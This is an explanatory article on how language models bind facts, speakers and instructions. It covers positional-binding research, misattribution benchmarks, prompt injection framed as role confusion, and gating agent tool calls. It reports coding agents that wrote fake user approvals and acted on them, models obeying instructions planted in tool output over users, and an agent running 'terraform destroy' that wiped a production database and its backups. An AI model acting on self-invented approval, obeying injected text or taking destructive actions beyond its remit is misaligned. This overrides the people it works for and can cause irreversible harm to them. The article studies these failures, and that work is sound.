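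The experiments covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. All nine were tested on two of the ten tasks, and two were tested on all ten. Results were similar across models and tasks. In a list of 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to a middle group. Many of the other answers came from the lexical or reflexive mechanism, and the rest were mostly words from groups close to the one the positional mechanism pointed to.

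### The formula, worked with numbers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the pattern in a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

Y_i = w_pos × N(i | P, σ²) + w_lex × [1 if i = L] + w_ref × [1 if i = R]

P, L and R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and the three *w*s are their strengths. (The lexical and reflexive strengths can also vary with L and R.) N is the height of a bell curve, or Gaussian, centred on P. The positional mechanism therefore raises the scores of P and its neighbours, while each of the others raises the score of a single group. The width of the curve depends on where P falls in a list of *n* groups:

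σ = α(P/n)² + β(P/n) + γ

To turn scores into probabilities, raise *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divide by the total for all the groups.

This example uses illustrative values, not the ones the researchers fitted. There are 20 groups, with w_pos = 15, w_lex = 4, w_ref = 2, α = −4.8, β = 4.8 and γ = 0.8. The lexical mechanism points to group 4 and the reflexive mechanism to group 16. If the positional mechanism points to group 10, P/n is 0.5 and σ = −1.2 + 2.4 + 0.8 = 2. If it points to group 20, P/n is 1 and σ = 0.8.

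A bell curve with a width of 2 has a height of about 0.199 at its centre, so group 10 scores 15 × 0.199 = 2.99. A width of 0.8 gives a height of about 0.499, so group 20 scores 7.48.

| Group | Score, position at 10 | Probability | Score, position at 20 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one position points to | 2.99 | 14% | 7.48 | 94% |
| Each one next to it | 2.64 | 10% | 3.43 | 2% |
| Group 4 (lexical) | 4.03 | 40% | 4.00 | 3% |
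| Group 16 (reflexive) | 2.03 | 5% | 2.00 | 0.4% |
| All others together | | 21% | | 1% |

The positional mechanism has the same weight in the middle of the list as at the end. In the middle, it spreads that weight over several groups, so the narrower lexical signal overrides it. At the end, it concentrates the weight on one group and easily overrides the lexical signal.

In ordinary text, all three mechanisms point to the same group. If that is group 10, its score is 2.99 + 4 + 2 = 8.99, and its probability is about 99%. A blurred position therefore does no harm as long as the other two mechanisms work. If they fail completely, the right group's probability is only 25%, and each of its neighbours has 18%. The formula predicts that errors in the middle of a long list tend to come from nearby entries, as the wrong colours in *InstaBind-Lite* tended to come from adjacent objects.

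Two further experiments on gemma-2-2b-it support this reading. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with one of the other mechanisms, the model consistently gave the answer that both mechanisms indicated. When they copied in a name or an answer that wasn't in the original text, so that its pointer had no target, the model's answers scattered around the group indicated by position.

### How well the formula fits

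The researchers fitted the formula to gemma-2-2b-it on a task about who played which kind of music on which instrument. They ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of P, L and R in a list of 20, and averaged the model's probabilities within each combination. They used 70% of the results to fit the formula and 15% for the final test. The table gives the similarity between predicted and actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. Each range covers questions about the first, second and third word in a group.

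| Prediction | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| All three mechanisms, with position as a single group | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 to 0.57 |
| Position only, as a single group | 0.42 to 0.46 |

On average, the full formula scored 0.95 and the older view, in which position picks out a single group, scored 0.44. The older view scored lower than treating every group as equally likely, because it puts all its probability on one group and is often wrong. Letting position blur raises its average to about 0.76, and adding the other two mechanisms without blur raises it to about 0.85, so either change closes most of the gap by itself. The formula describes averages over many texts, so a high similarity score doesn't mean it can predict an individual answer.

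To test longer texts, the researchers inserted filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total. The pattern held at first, but with more filler the lexical mechanism weakened and information about position became less precise. At the longest length, this information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The researchers suggest this could help explain why models often miss facts in the middle of long texts.

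The number of entities also matters separately from the length of the text. Padding shorter lists to the length of a list of 20 groups changed the results little. Over that range, adding groups reduced the precision of positional information more than adding text did.

These experiments don't measure how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. The texts came from templates, every name and object in a text was different, and the researchers forced the mechanisms to disagree. Position decides only 20% of answers in the middle of a list, but the other 80% would not necessarily be wrong in ordinary text. The experiments also don't test two people with similar names, such as the two Alexes. The lexical mechanism might confuse them, but the formula assumes that this mechanism always points to exactly one group.

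### How often models mix up entities in a text

Error rates for simple lists vary widely between models. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models a list of eight entities, each with a task, followed by 64 random tokens, and then asked for one entity's task. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, was right 97.9% of the time, and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct was right 94.3% of the time. The other 14, many of them small or old, correctly answered between 11% and 68.5% of 200 test questions. Picking one of the eight tasks at random would be right 12.5% of the time, so the weakest models did no better than chance. Some of the errors may not be misbindings, because a model could also name a task that was not on the list.

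Distance makes the problem worse for small models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave models with 2 to 3 billion parameters a text that sets KEY1 to "apple" and, after some filler, KEY2 to "banana". After more filler, they asked the models for the value of KEY1. In 65% to 100% of errors, depending on the model and the length of the text, the models gave a wrong value rather than no value. They often favoured the most recent value in the text.

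Repeating the right pairing close to the question almost eliminated these errors. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 right answers out of 400 to 399. This repair is limited because it requires knowing in advance which pairing the question will ask about. The repeated pairing also contains the most recent value, so a model that always gives the latest value would score just as well. A fairer test would repeat every pairing and check whether the model picks the right one.

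Stronger models can fail on very short texts when the grammar attaches two facts to one word. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested models on sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The models had to finish a sentence about who prepares or consumes what, without reasoning first. Qwen3-32B did little better than guessing, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, often failed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most reliable. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."

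This is probably because the activations at "food" have to hold two bindings at once. Bogdan and Lindsey found that a token can hold information about two entities, but the model can't use all of it. In the text "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the activations for Bob also contain a separate record of Alice. Changing that record affected the model's answer to "Who came after Alice?" but had almost no effect when the model had to say whether anyone was tall or name the tall character. For those questions, the model relied on the activations at Alice's sentence.

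In longer texts with similar entities, the measured effects are small. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compared different kinds of distractors in texts of about 20,000 tokens. A Claude model's accuracy was 11 percentage points lower with distractors in the same format as the relevant entry than with unrelated filler. For GPT-4.1, the difference was only 3 points, which could be chance. Distractors with names similar to the right one produced no clear drop for any model. However, about 35% of calls to Claude failed at this length in companion runs, and the accuracy figures exclude failed calls, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

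Real group conversations seem to be harder for models than tidy lists. *CL-bench Life* (2026) classified the errors models made in messy group conversations. These included failing to notice that two names refer to one person and relying on information that someone had later corrected. The most common type was role confusion, in which the model misidentifies who has authority or responsibility. Role confusion can be a misbinding, where the model attaches one person's role to another, but it can also come from a poor guess about a role that nobody stated.

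Reasoning before answering lets a model write down each link, but it doesn't make the links reliable when there are many changes to track. *CogniLoad* (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles in which people's attributes change from sentence to sentence and the question is about one person. Apart from cases where a model ran out of space, the most common failure was giving the wrong final attribute for that person. For nearly every model, these errors became more common as the puzzles got harder. The scoring doesn't distinguish between giving another person's attribute and giving an old attribute of the right person, so only some of these errors may be misbindings.

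### Similar people in trained memory

Models also confuse people they learned about in training. This looks like misbinding, but the links between names and facts are in the model's weights rather than in the text, so the causes and remedies can differ. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested for this confusion with TrapQA, a benchmark that includes 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a scientist with details that fit both, then adds one fact that rules out one of them.

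A question on Hu and colleagues' project page describes a theoretical physicist who studied at Cambridge, received the Copley Medal and was Lucasian Professor of Mathematics, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Paul Dirac and Stephen Hawking. Dirac won the prize, so the answer is Hawking.

The models answered each question twice, once with only the two names and once with a profile of each scientist in the prompt. The table shows their error rates.

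| Model | Reasoning | Names only | Profiles in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | none | 37.2% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | yes | 10.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3% | 0% |

Putting the profiles in the prompt removed nearly all the errors, so these models could keep two people's facts apart in a text even when they confused the same people from memory. Two profiles are a much easier test than a list of 20, so this doesn't show that the models would do as well with more profiles. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT-5.2 a little and Gemini not at all. Gemini's error rates may be low partly because it helped write the questions.

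Missing knowledge explains only some of the errors. Hu and colleagues also asked directly about the deciding fact, with a separate question for each scientist. With low reasoning, Claude answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. Across the eight settings, 36% to 80% of the errors came from pairs for which the model had answered both direct questions correctly.

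With low reasoning, Claude was wrong 17% of the time when the wrong answer was the more famous scientist and 34% of the time when it wasn't, the opposite of what a preference for famous scientists would produce. Hu and colleagues suggest that the cause is a strong association between a person and a particular fact. In another of their questions, the description says that the scientist did *not* formulate special relativity, and some models still choose Einstein over Enrico Fermi. That error could come from overlooking the word "not" rather than from confusing the two men.

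Hu and colleagues also argue mathematically that associations common in the training data can outweigh the deciding fact in the question. The basic version of the argument assumes that the question doesn't shift the model's preference between the two candidates, which is close to assuming the conclusion. A more general version allows the question some influence but requires the association to be strong enough to overcome it. They couldn't measure how common the associations were, because the companies that make these models don't publish their training data.

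## Keeping track of who gave an instruction and what it applies to

A fact about Ann and an order from a user reach a language model in the same form, as tokens in one long row. The harness joins the whole conversation into a single sequence. As Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, explain, markers divide that sequence into roles. The main ones are:

- **System:** standing instructions from the operator, the company that runs the product.
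- **User:** messages from the person using it.
- **Assistant:** the model's own earlier replies.
- **Tool:** material such as web pages, files and test results.

Messages have different authority depending on their role. "Use the 2025 price list" is a rule in a system message, a request in a user's message, and only part of a document when a tool returns it. The words are the same in each case, so the model has to link each passage to its role marker to determine whether to follow it.

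The label on a message does not always match its author. According to Claude Platform Docs' *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, tool results reach Claude in separate blocks inside user messages. If a user types something while Claude is busy, an application may pass it on in a system message that identifies the sender. *F 002 claude user role is not human*, a note on the logs of one Claude Code project, found that 86.7% of the entries labeled "user" were tool results or text that Claude Code had inserted, rather than plausible human input.

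### Coding agents that answered for the user

Dwyer's "Please deploy" incident is one of several reports from 2026 in which Claude Code wrote a message and then acted on it as if the user had sent it. In a second, harmless case that Dwyer describes, Claude Code failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to retry the missing routes. It then answered as if it were Dwyer, writing "That's enough, thanks!" and adding that it would check the Paris route manually. Another user, nathell, shared a transcript in which Claude asked whether to commit its progress (save it to the project's history) and took its own answer as approval.

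*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same thing during unattended work. While checking on training runs in a loop, Claude Code sometimes wrote a message beginning "Human:" between checks and followed it, even when the message told it to change how it monitored the runs. This happened with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

A commenter on the post had seen a similar case in late March. Claude asked whether to commit some changes, a notice arrived that a background agent had finished, and then a message appeared that began "Yes, please commit." The commenter interrupted and said they hadn't typed it. Claude agreed and disregarded the message, whereas in Dwyer's case it insisted that the user had written it.

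These are individual reports, and the rate is unknown. Dwyer saw the problem a few times in one day and then not for months, and suspects that people notice it only when the tool gives itself permission to do something bad. If so, harmless cases are probably underreported. Another commenter worried that a model inclined to skip a failing test could invent a user who allows it, and would then treat cheating as consistent with obeying.

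### Is the model or the software at fault?

There are two mistakes to explain. The model wrote a message in the user's voice, and later it attributed that message to the user.

The first can happen because language models learn from text by all kinds of speakers, so they can continue either side of a conversation. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that markers separating the speakers' turns normally prevent this. Without them, a model receives an undivided block of text and may well continue the user's part.

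The second mistake need not be the model's. As Dwyer first suspected, the harness may have filed the invented message under the user's marker.

A similar case came from Cursor, another company's coding tool, which was running Claude Opus 4.7. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a user describes being offered several options in May 2026 and then seeing a message they had never sent, with option B selected. The agent acted on it. Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs, one in their software and one in the model's output. The software sometimes prompted the model to continue an interrupted reply when the reply was already complete. Separately, the model sometimes repeated the tags that mark a user's message, which made its output look like a real message.

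Something similar may have happened in Claude Code. The approval in late March came right after a notice about a background agent, and a notice that arrives where the user's reply should be is easy to mistake for that reply. Anthropic later added a statement to these notices that no human has replied, to stop Claude Code from acting on invented approvals. The change suggests that unclear notices were part of the problem, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote the approvals.

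Anthropic's April 2026 account of complaints about Claude Code doesn't settle the question, because none of the three causes it lists involves invented user messages. Those causes are a lower default level of reasoning, the bug that cleared old reasoning, and an instruction to be less wordy.

The reported link with very long conversations is also uncertain. It would fit the finding that language models represent position less precisely as a text gets longer. But an agent that works alone for hours also accumulates many machine-written entries labeled as the user's, so length may not be the cause.

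A saved session would show which marker the disputed message carried, but not how often the model misreads a correct marker. Researchers could measure that by running the same conversation many times outside the coding tool, with the message under the assistant's marker in half the runs and the user's in the other half, and asking the model after each run who wrote the message. If the model often named the user when the message was under the assistant's marker, the model would be misbinding. If it nearly always followed the marker, the harness would be the more likely cause. Repeating the test with shorter and longer conversations would show whether length matters.

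### Can models recognise their own messages?

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran much the same test on short conversations with 25 open models. They placed a neutral passage of about 50 to 65 tokens in an assistant, user or system message, changing only the role marking, and asked the model who wrote it. They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for the assistant version than for either the user or the system version.

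Only seven of the 25 models passed. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the other messages.

To see whether the models keep track of the source internally, Li and colleagues compared the activations for the three versions of each passage:

R = (distance between the user and system versions) ÷ (average distance from the assistant version to those two)

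If the user and system versions are 1 unit apart and the assistant version is 4 units from each, R is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25, so the assistant version is well separated from the other two. The same calculation with the user version as the odd one out gives 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6. A layer counts as marking the model's own messages if the assistant version has the lowest of the three ratios for at least 80% of the passages. A model needs at least one such layer after the first third of its depth.

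Thirteen models met this condition, including all seven that recognised their own messages. If the two abilities were unrelated, the chance of this would be about 0.4%, because only 1,716 of the 480,700 ways to choose seven models out of 25 fall entirely within the 13.

Li and colleagues showed through interventions that the models use this internal mark. In six of the seven models, one of them tested in two modes, they replaced a small part of the activations for the model's own message with the corresponding part from the user version. The models then answered "you" at most 7% of the time. The reverse change made every model more likely to claim a message that carried the user's marker, though the size of the effect varied a lot. The models could still report the last number in the message, so the edit had not simply garbled the text.

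A model that can say who wrote a message when asked may still fail to act on that information. In a second task, the writer of a message claimed to have picked a secret number. The model should wait for a guess if it had written the message, and make a guess if the user had. Two of the models that could say who wrote a message didn't behave differently in the two situations.

The models that failed tended to err in the same direction as Claude Code. Eight of the 12 models without the internal mark could reason before answering, but even then they identified no more than 8% of their own messages as their own. They attributed nearly all the rest to someone else, or gave no clear answer. People also tend to attribute words to someone else when they wrongly believe they have seen or heard them before, but these models may simply default to another answer.

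One control experiment makes it harder to separate model faults from software faults. The software that formats conversations for Qwen3.8-27B normally adds an empty reasoning block to the model's earlier replies. When Li and colleagues left it out, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10 if the model answered immediately. If it reasoned first, it still attributed 63% of its messages to itself. A small change in how a harness presents old replies can therefore cause a model to stop attributing them to itself, even though they still carry the assistant's marker.

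These results don't show how Claude would do, because Li and colleagues tested only open models. The conversations were also much shorter than a coding session, and in the main test the model's own message came first, which is unusual. When the message instead answered a user's request, five of 17 models recognised their own messages.

The passages were also neutral in style, whereas an invented message like "Please deploy" sounds like something a user would write. Ye and colleagues found that models' internal representation of who is speaking follows the style of a text more than its markers.

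### Do models follow the right source?

Most studies of source markers test which of two conflicting instructions a model follows, not whether the model recognizes where each instruction came from. The usual order of priority, often called the instruction hierarchy, puts system messages above user messages and user messages above text from tools.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) summarises two benchmarks from 2025. In IHEval, models did much worse when instructions conflicted, and explaining in the prompt which instructions took priority hardly helped. In Control Illusion, models responded more to social signs of authority in the wording than to the intended order of priority.

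Newer models vary enormously in how they handle conflicting instructions. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work at the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In one set, a user asked for something that the system message ruled out. In the other, text from a tool contained an instruction that the user had not given. The table shows how often a selection of the models kept to the higher-priority source. The last column compares conversations that had no warning about text from tools with those that had a detailed warning.

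| Model | System over user | User over tool | User over tool, no warning → detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% → 100.0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 93.7% → 99.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 84.2% → 99.5% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% | 61.4% → 83.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 31.0% → 88.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% | 28.6% → 40.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% → 5.5% |
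| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% | 63.4% → 76.2% |

In similar conversations without a conflict, the models succeeded 97% to 98% of the time on average, so most of the failures come from the conflict itself. Warnings helped more than the 2025 results suggest, though they made no difference for Qwen 3. Grok 4.20 evidently had the information it needed to tell the sources apart but didn't use it until the prompt included a warning.

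A model that follows an instruction from the wrong source may still track where the instruction came from. On average, models resisted 94% of instructions from tools to close other people's support tickets, but only 46% of instructions to answer in a different language. If they had simply lost track of the source, they should have resisted both about equally often. Many of them probably responded to what the instruction asked for and followed it if it seemed harmless. That would be a failure to prioritize sources correctly rather than a binding failure, though the result is the same when a harmful instruction looks harmless.

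*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined activations as well as answers. When a system message and a user message conflicted over things like format and wording, some of the eight models favoured the system message and some favoured the user. For others, it made no difference which message an instruction was in. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but the researchers could read information about which instruction would win from its activations. By adjusting these activations, they raised the share of conflicts in which it obeyed the system message from 13% to 53%. This shows that the outcome could be changed, but not that the model had correctly identified who gave each instruction, because the information was about which instruction would win rather than who gave it. They tried the adjustment on only one model and four conflicts.

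A combined test would separate the two kinds of failure. It could build on the benchmark in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), which gives each task once with only the higher-priority instruction and once with a conflicting one added. The drop between the two versions shows the effect of the conflict. If researchers also asked the model who gave each instruction, as Li and colleagues did, they could count how often it names the wrong source in the tasks it fails only when the conflicting instruction is added.

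The same confusion affects models that grade other models. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that AI judges tended to prefer answers that followed the user and broke the system message's rules. On examples from IHEval, which often contain such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing.

Training a model to distrust text from tools can also make it distrust a genuine instruction. Claude Platform Docs warn that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message that comes right after a tool result, because they can mistake it for untrusted text. Developers who want to pass on a user's words at that point should put them in the user message instead. The documentation doesn't report how often the error occurs. It looks like a binding failure in which the model gives a genuine instruction the untrusted status of the text next to it.

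### Which item does an instruction apply to?

A model that knows who gave an instruction can still apply it to the wrong thing. Suppose a user writes, "Shorten the first section and leave the second as it is." There are four possible results:

| First section | Second section | Instructions met | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | Unchanged | 2 of 2 | Nothing |
| Unchanged | Shorter | 0 of 2 | The model applied the instruction to the wrong section |
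| Unchanged | Unchanged | 1 of 2 | The model forgot or ignored the request to shorten |
| Shorter | Shorter | 1 of 2 | The model applied the request too widely, or forgot the exception |

Only the second row is clearly a binding failure. A benchmark that reports the share of instructions met would not reveal it, because one swap lowers that share as much as two forgotten requests. The swap would also pass a benchmark that checks only whether the document got shorter. Researchers therefore need to record what happened to each section, including those that should have stayed the same.

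Researchers also need to rule out habits. A model that always shortens the longest section will appear to have misapplied the instruction whenever the user meant a different section. Reversing the request so that it targets the second section exposes the habit, because the model makes the same edit both times. Asking the model afterwards which section it was supposed to shorten would show whether it lost the link between the instruction and its target. If it names the right section, it kept that link but edited the wrong text.

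If models store instructions the way Gur-Arieh and colleagues described for lists of facts, an edit meant for section 5 of a long document should end up in section 4 or 6 more often than in section 9. Random guessing would spread the errors evenly across the other sections.

Weaker models seem likely to make such errors, given the mixed-up appearances in Tian and colleagues' generated images and the mixed-up tasks in Ravulapalli and colleagues' lists. But neither experiment involved editing a document.

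Some system messages in *IH-Benchmark* restrict which tools a model may use. On average, models obeyed a ban on one tool 89.5% of the time, a ban on all tools but one 70.4% of the time, and a ban on every tool 53.2% of the time. The complete ban was the hardest to obey, but it should have been the easiest if models mainly failed by attaching the ban to the wrong tool, because it covers every tool. A model that breaks it must have forgotten the rule, ignored it or put the user's request first. Some violations of the narrower bans could still be misbindings, but McCauley and colleagues' pass-or-fail scores don't separate those from the rest.

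### Several speakers in one text

Markers don't separate the speakers in a meeting transcript or group chat that a user pastes into a conversation, because the whole text arrives under one marker. Only the names inside the text show who said what. If Maria writes "I'll approve the budget on Friday" and Tom replies "Go ahead and pay the supplier", the model has to link each line to its speaker and identify which of them can authorise a payment. The role confusion that *CL-bench Life* found in group conversations could come from a mistake in either step.

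Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, tested a much simpler case with only two parties. Two copies of the same model each had a different private priority. One copy could read the other's key-value cache, the stored results that let attention draw on earlier tokens, instead of exchanging text. In one layout, the partner's cache occupied the same token positions as the receiving model's own context. The receiver could always report a fact that only its partner's cache contained, so the information got through. But even though the text in the cache named the owner, the receiver gave its partner's priority as its own in about half its answers, as often as a model that ignored ownership would have.

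Placing the partner's cache in front of the receiver's own context reduced these errors to 5% in Qwen3-4B but only to 43% in Llama-3.1-8B. The receiver also became less likely to correctly attribute the partner's priority to the partner, so at least part of the improvement came from mentioning that priority less rather than from keeping better track of whose it was. Few products link models this way today, and both models are small. In an ordinary transcript, each speaker's words have their own positions, which should make it easier to track who said what. A fair test would swap the speakers' names in a transcript, keep the words fixed, and check whether the model's answers about who said what also swap.

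## Agents that choose the right action and the wrong target

When a model only writes text, a person can spot a misattributed line before anyone acts on it. An agent calls tools such as an email program or a database, so the same mistake can lead it to send a message to the wrong person or delete the wrong file.

### From a request to a tool call

Suppose a user writes, "Email Alex about the launch." The agent gets from that sentence to a sent message in four steps:

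1. It picks out the words that refer to something, here "Alex" and "the launch".
2. It searches the contacts for candidates and finds Alex Chen and Alex Moreno.
3. It chooses one and writes that person's address into the tool call.
4. The email program sends the message to that address.

The email program receives only an address, so it can't check whether the address belongs to the Alex the user meant.

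The error can start at any of the last three steps. The search may return only Moreno. The agent may see both people and choose the wrong one, or choose Chen but copy Moreno's address from the next line. Or the address may no longer belong to the person the agent thinks it does. Choosing or copying the wrong entry is a binding failure if the agent's input showed which Alex the user meant. An incomplete search result or an outdated address can lead the agent to the wrong person without a binding failure.

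Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, define the error by its outcome. An action *a* is an entity binding failure if:

t(a) = t* and ê(a) ≠ e*

Here t(a) is the tool the agent used, t* is the right tool, ê(a) is the entity the agent chose and e* is the one the user intended. Emailing the wrong Alex meets both conditions, but cancelling a meeting the user wanted to move does not, because the tool is wrong. The definition doesn't depend on what caused the error, so it also covers errors from bad searches and unlucky guesses.

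If a request mentions several entities, one wrong choice is enough to cause an error. If an agent chooses each entity correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will make no mistakes in about 90% of requests with two entities and about 77% of requests with five.

### A gate before the action

Suresh Babu and Indukuri propose a gate between choosing a tool and running it. The gate first checks that the agent has found every kind of entity the tool needs, such as a person for an email. Both Alexes are people, so this check can't tell them apart. The gate then gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the request, and the best candidate has to pass two tests:

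s(best) > τ

s(best) − s(second best) > δ

The first test requires a minimum confidence, τ, and the second requires a minimum margin over the runner-up, δ. If either test fails, the agent asks the user. The table shows four cases with illustrative scores, using τ = 0.7 and δ = 0.2.

| Situation | Chen | Moreno | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Chen works on the launch | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Email Chen |
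| Both work on the launch | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | Ask |
| Neither has a clear link to the launch | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Ask |
| Only Chen works on the launch, but the agent has swapped their jobs | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Email Moreno |

The last row is a true misbinding, and it passes both tests. The gate detects uncertainty, but a model that has attached Chen's job to Moreno may be fully confident. Catching that error would require scores from another source, such as a lookup of who is on the launch team. The margin test also can't catch it if the search returned only Moreno, because there is no runner-up to compare.

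### An experiment with 60 tasks

Suresh Babu and Indukuri wrote 60 tasks to measure how often agents choose the wrong target. The tasks involved email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking, and each came with a simulated office system containing similar-looking entries. Five models (Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and two from Amazon) did every task with six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs, or 300 per method. The models chose the right tool every time.

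| Method | What was different | Right | Wrong target | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Semantic filter | The agent saw only tools related to the request | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Causal filter | The agent saw only tools needed for the next step | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| Entity retrieval | The agent also got a list of candidates | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Confidence gate | The agent could act only if one candidate clearly fitted best | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
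| Gate with evidence | The agent also had to record evidence for its choice | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

"Deferred" means the agent asked a question or declined to act. The instructions for the first four methods required a specific action on a specific target, while the two gates allowed the agent to ask. The experiment therefore compares agents that had to act with agents that didn't. Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that different prompts might have made the ungated methods safer.

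The gates in the experiment were also simpler than the formula. They were prompts to compare the candidates and act only on a well-supported choice. The experiment didn't calculate scores or set values for τ and δ, so the results don't show which thresholds would work.

### Which errors were binding failures?

The errors came from only a few kinds of task. The paper gives percentages for each kind, from which we can work out the number of runs. The causal filter made one error fewer than the direct method, and its error rate on temporal tasks was 97.5% rather than 100%. One run must therefore be 2.5% of the temporal runs, so there were 40 of them, or eight tasks run on each of five models.

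| Kind of task | Tasks | Wrong targets with the direct method |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal (the right target depends on a date or on which event it is) | 8 | 40 of 40 |
| Truly ambiguous | 5 | 25 of 25 |
| Shared names, or one name across several systems | 13 | 13 of 65 |
| Unambiguous, document versions, similar accounts, near-duplicates | 34 | 0 of 170 |

The 25 errors on truly ambiguous tasks are not binding failures. In one of these tasks, the user asked the agent to delete an old launch plan when there were several. The request didn't identify which one, so the agent had no correct target to bind. The instructions required the agent to act, and the scoring counted any action on these tasks as wrong, so the agent could not avoid an error. Without these tasks, the direct method's error rate falls from 26% to 19% (53 of 275 runs).

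The 40 temporal errors are harder to classify. Typically, a model rescheduled an internal meeting about a launch instead of the launch event. If the models had been guessing between two events, the chance of being wrong 40 times out of 40 would be about one in a trillion. Either all five models made the same systematic error, or they read the requests differently from the people who wrote the answer key. Showing the tasks to several careful people would help show which explanation is right.

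The 13 errors involving shared names are the best candidates for binding failures. Because 13 is not a multiple of five, at least one of the five models must have solved a task that another got wrong, which suggests that the information needed was available. Binding failures occurred in about 5% of the runs with an identifiable target if only these 13 errors count, and in 19% if the temporal errors count too.

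No model chose the wrong record or account in any run of the tasks with near-duplicate records or similar accounts, though these tasks should be the hardest if similar entities interfere with each other. The tasks may have been too easy to show interference, since each agent had only one step to take and a tidy set of records to search.

### What the gates cost

The confidence gate deferred in 205 of its 300 runs. Only 25 of those involved a truly ambiguous request, so in the other 180 (60% of all runs) it deferred even though the target was identifiable. The gate with evidence did this in 197 runs (66%). The paper reports that neither gate ever asked for unnecessary clarification, but it counts a question as unnecessary only if the task was in the "unambiguous" category. This excludes questions about a request with two Alexes and a clear clue about which one the user meant.

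The confidence gate blocked all 78 of the direct method's wrong actions, whereas blocking 205 runs at random would have let about 25 through. But it took 205 deferrals to prevent those 78 errors, or about 2.6 for each. If each deferral means asking the user one question, the gate is worth having only when a wrong action does more harm than 2.6 questions. That is easily true of deleting the wrong customer's account, but perhaps not of opening the wrong document. In ordinary work, wrong targets are presumably much rarer than 26%, so the same rate of deferral would mean many more questions per error prevented.

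One solution is to set stricter thresholds for more harmful actions. Suresh Babu and Indukuri sort actions into four levels of risk, from reading to deleting, but use the levels only to weight errors.

The wording of an agent's question can also affect whether the user catches a wrong target. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, which suggests that many approve out of habit. A question such as "Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex Moreno from accounts?" requires the user to choose between the candidates instead of just saying yes.

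### Incidents in which the name or command was misleading

Reports of real incidents show that a path, setting or command can refer to something other than what the agent expects. The experiment left out this problem because each identifier in its tasks always referred to the same thing.

In February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live systems behind an online course platform. The platform's owner, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Grigorev used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems and lists the ones it manages in a "state file". That file was still on an old computer, so Terraform's list was empty and it began to build duplicates. Grigorev stopped it, asked Claude to delete only the duplicates, and copied the old files across. Claude unpacked them, which replaced the new state file with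 the old one, and then ran `terraform destroy`, which deleted the live systems listed in the old file.

That command deletes whatever the state file lists, without naming a target. The file now listed the live platform, including two and a half years of students' work. The command also deleted the automatic backups, and Amazon took 24 hours to restore the data from a copy that Grigorev could not see.

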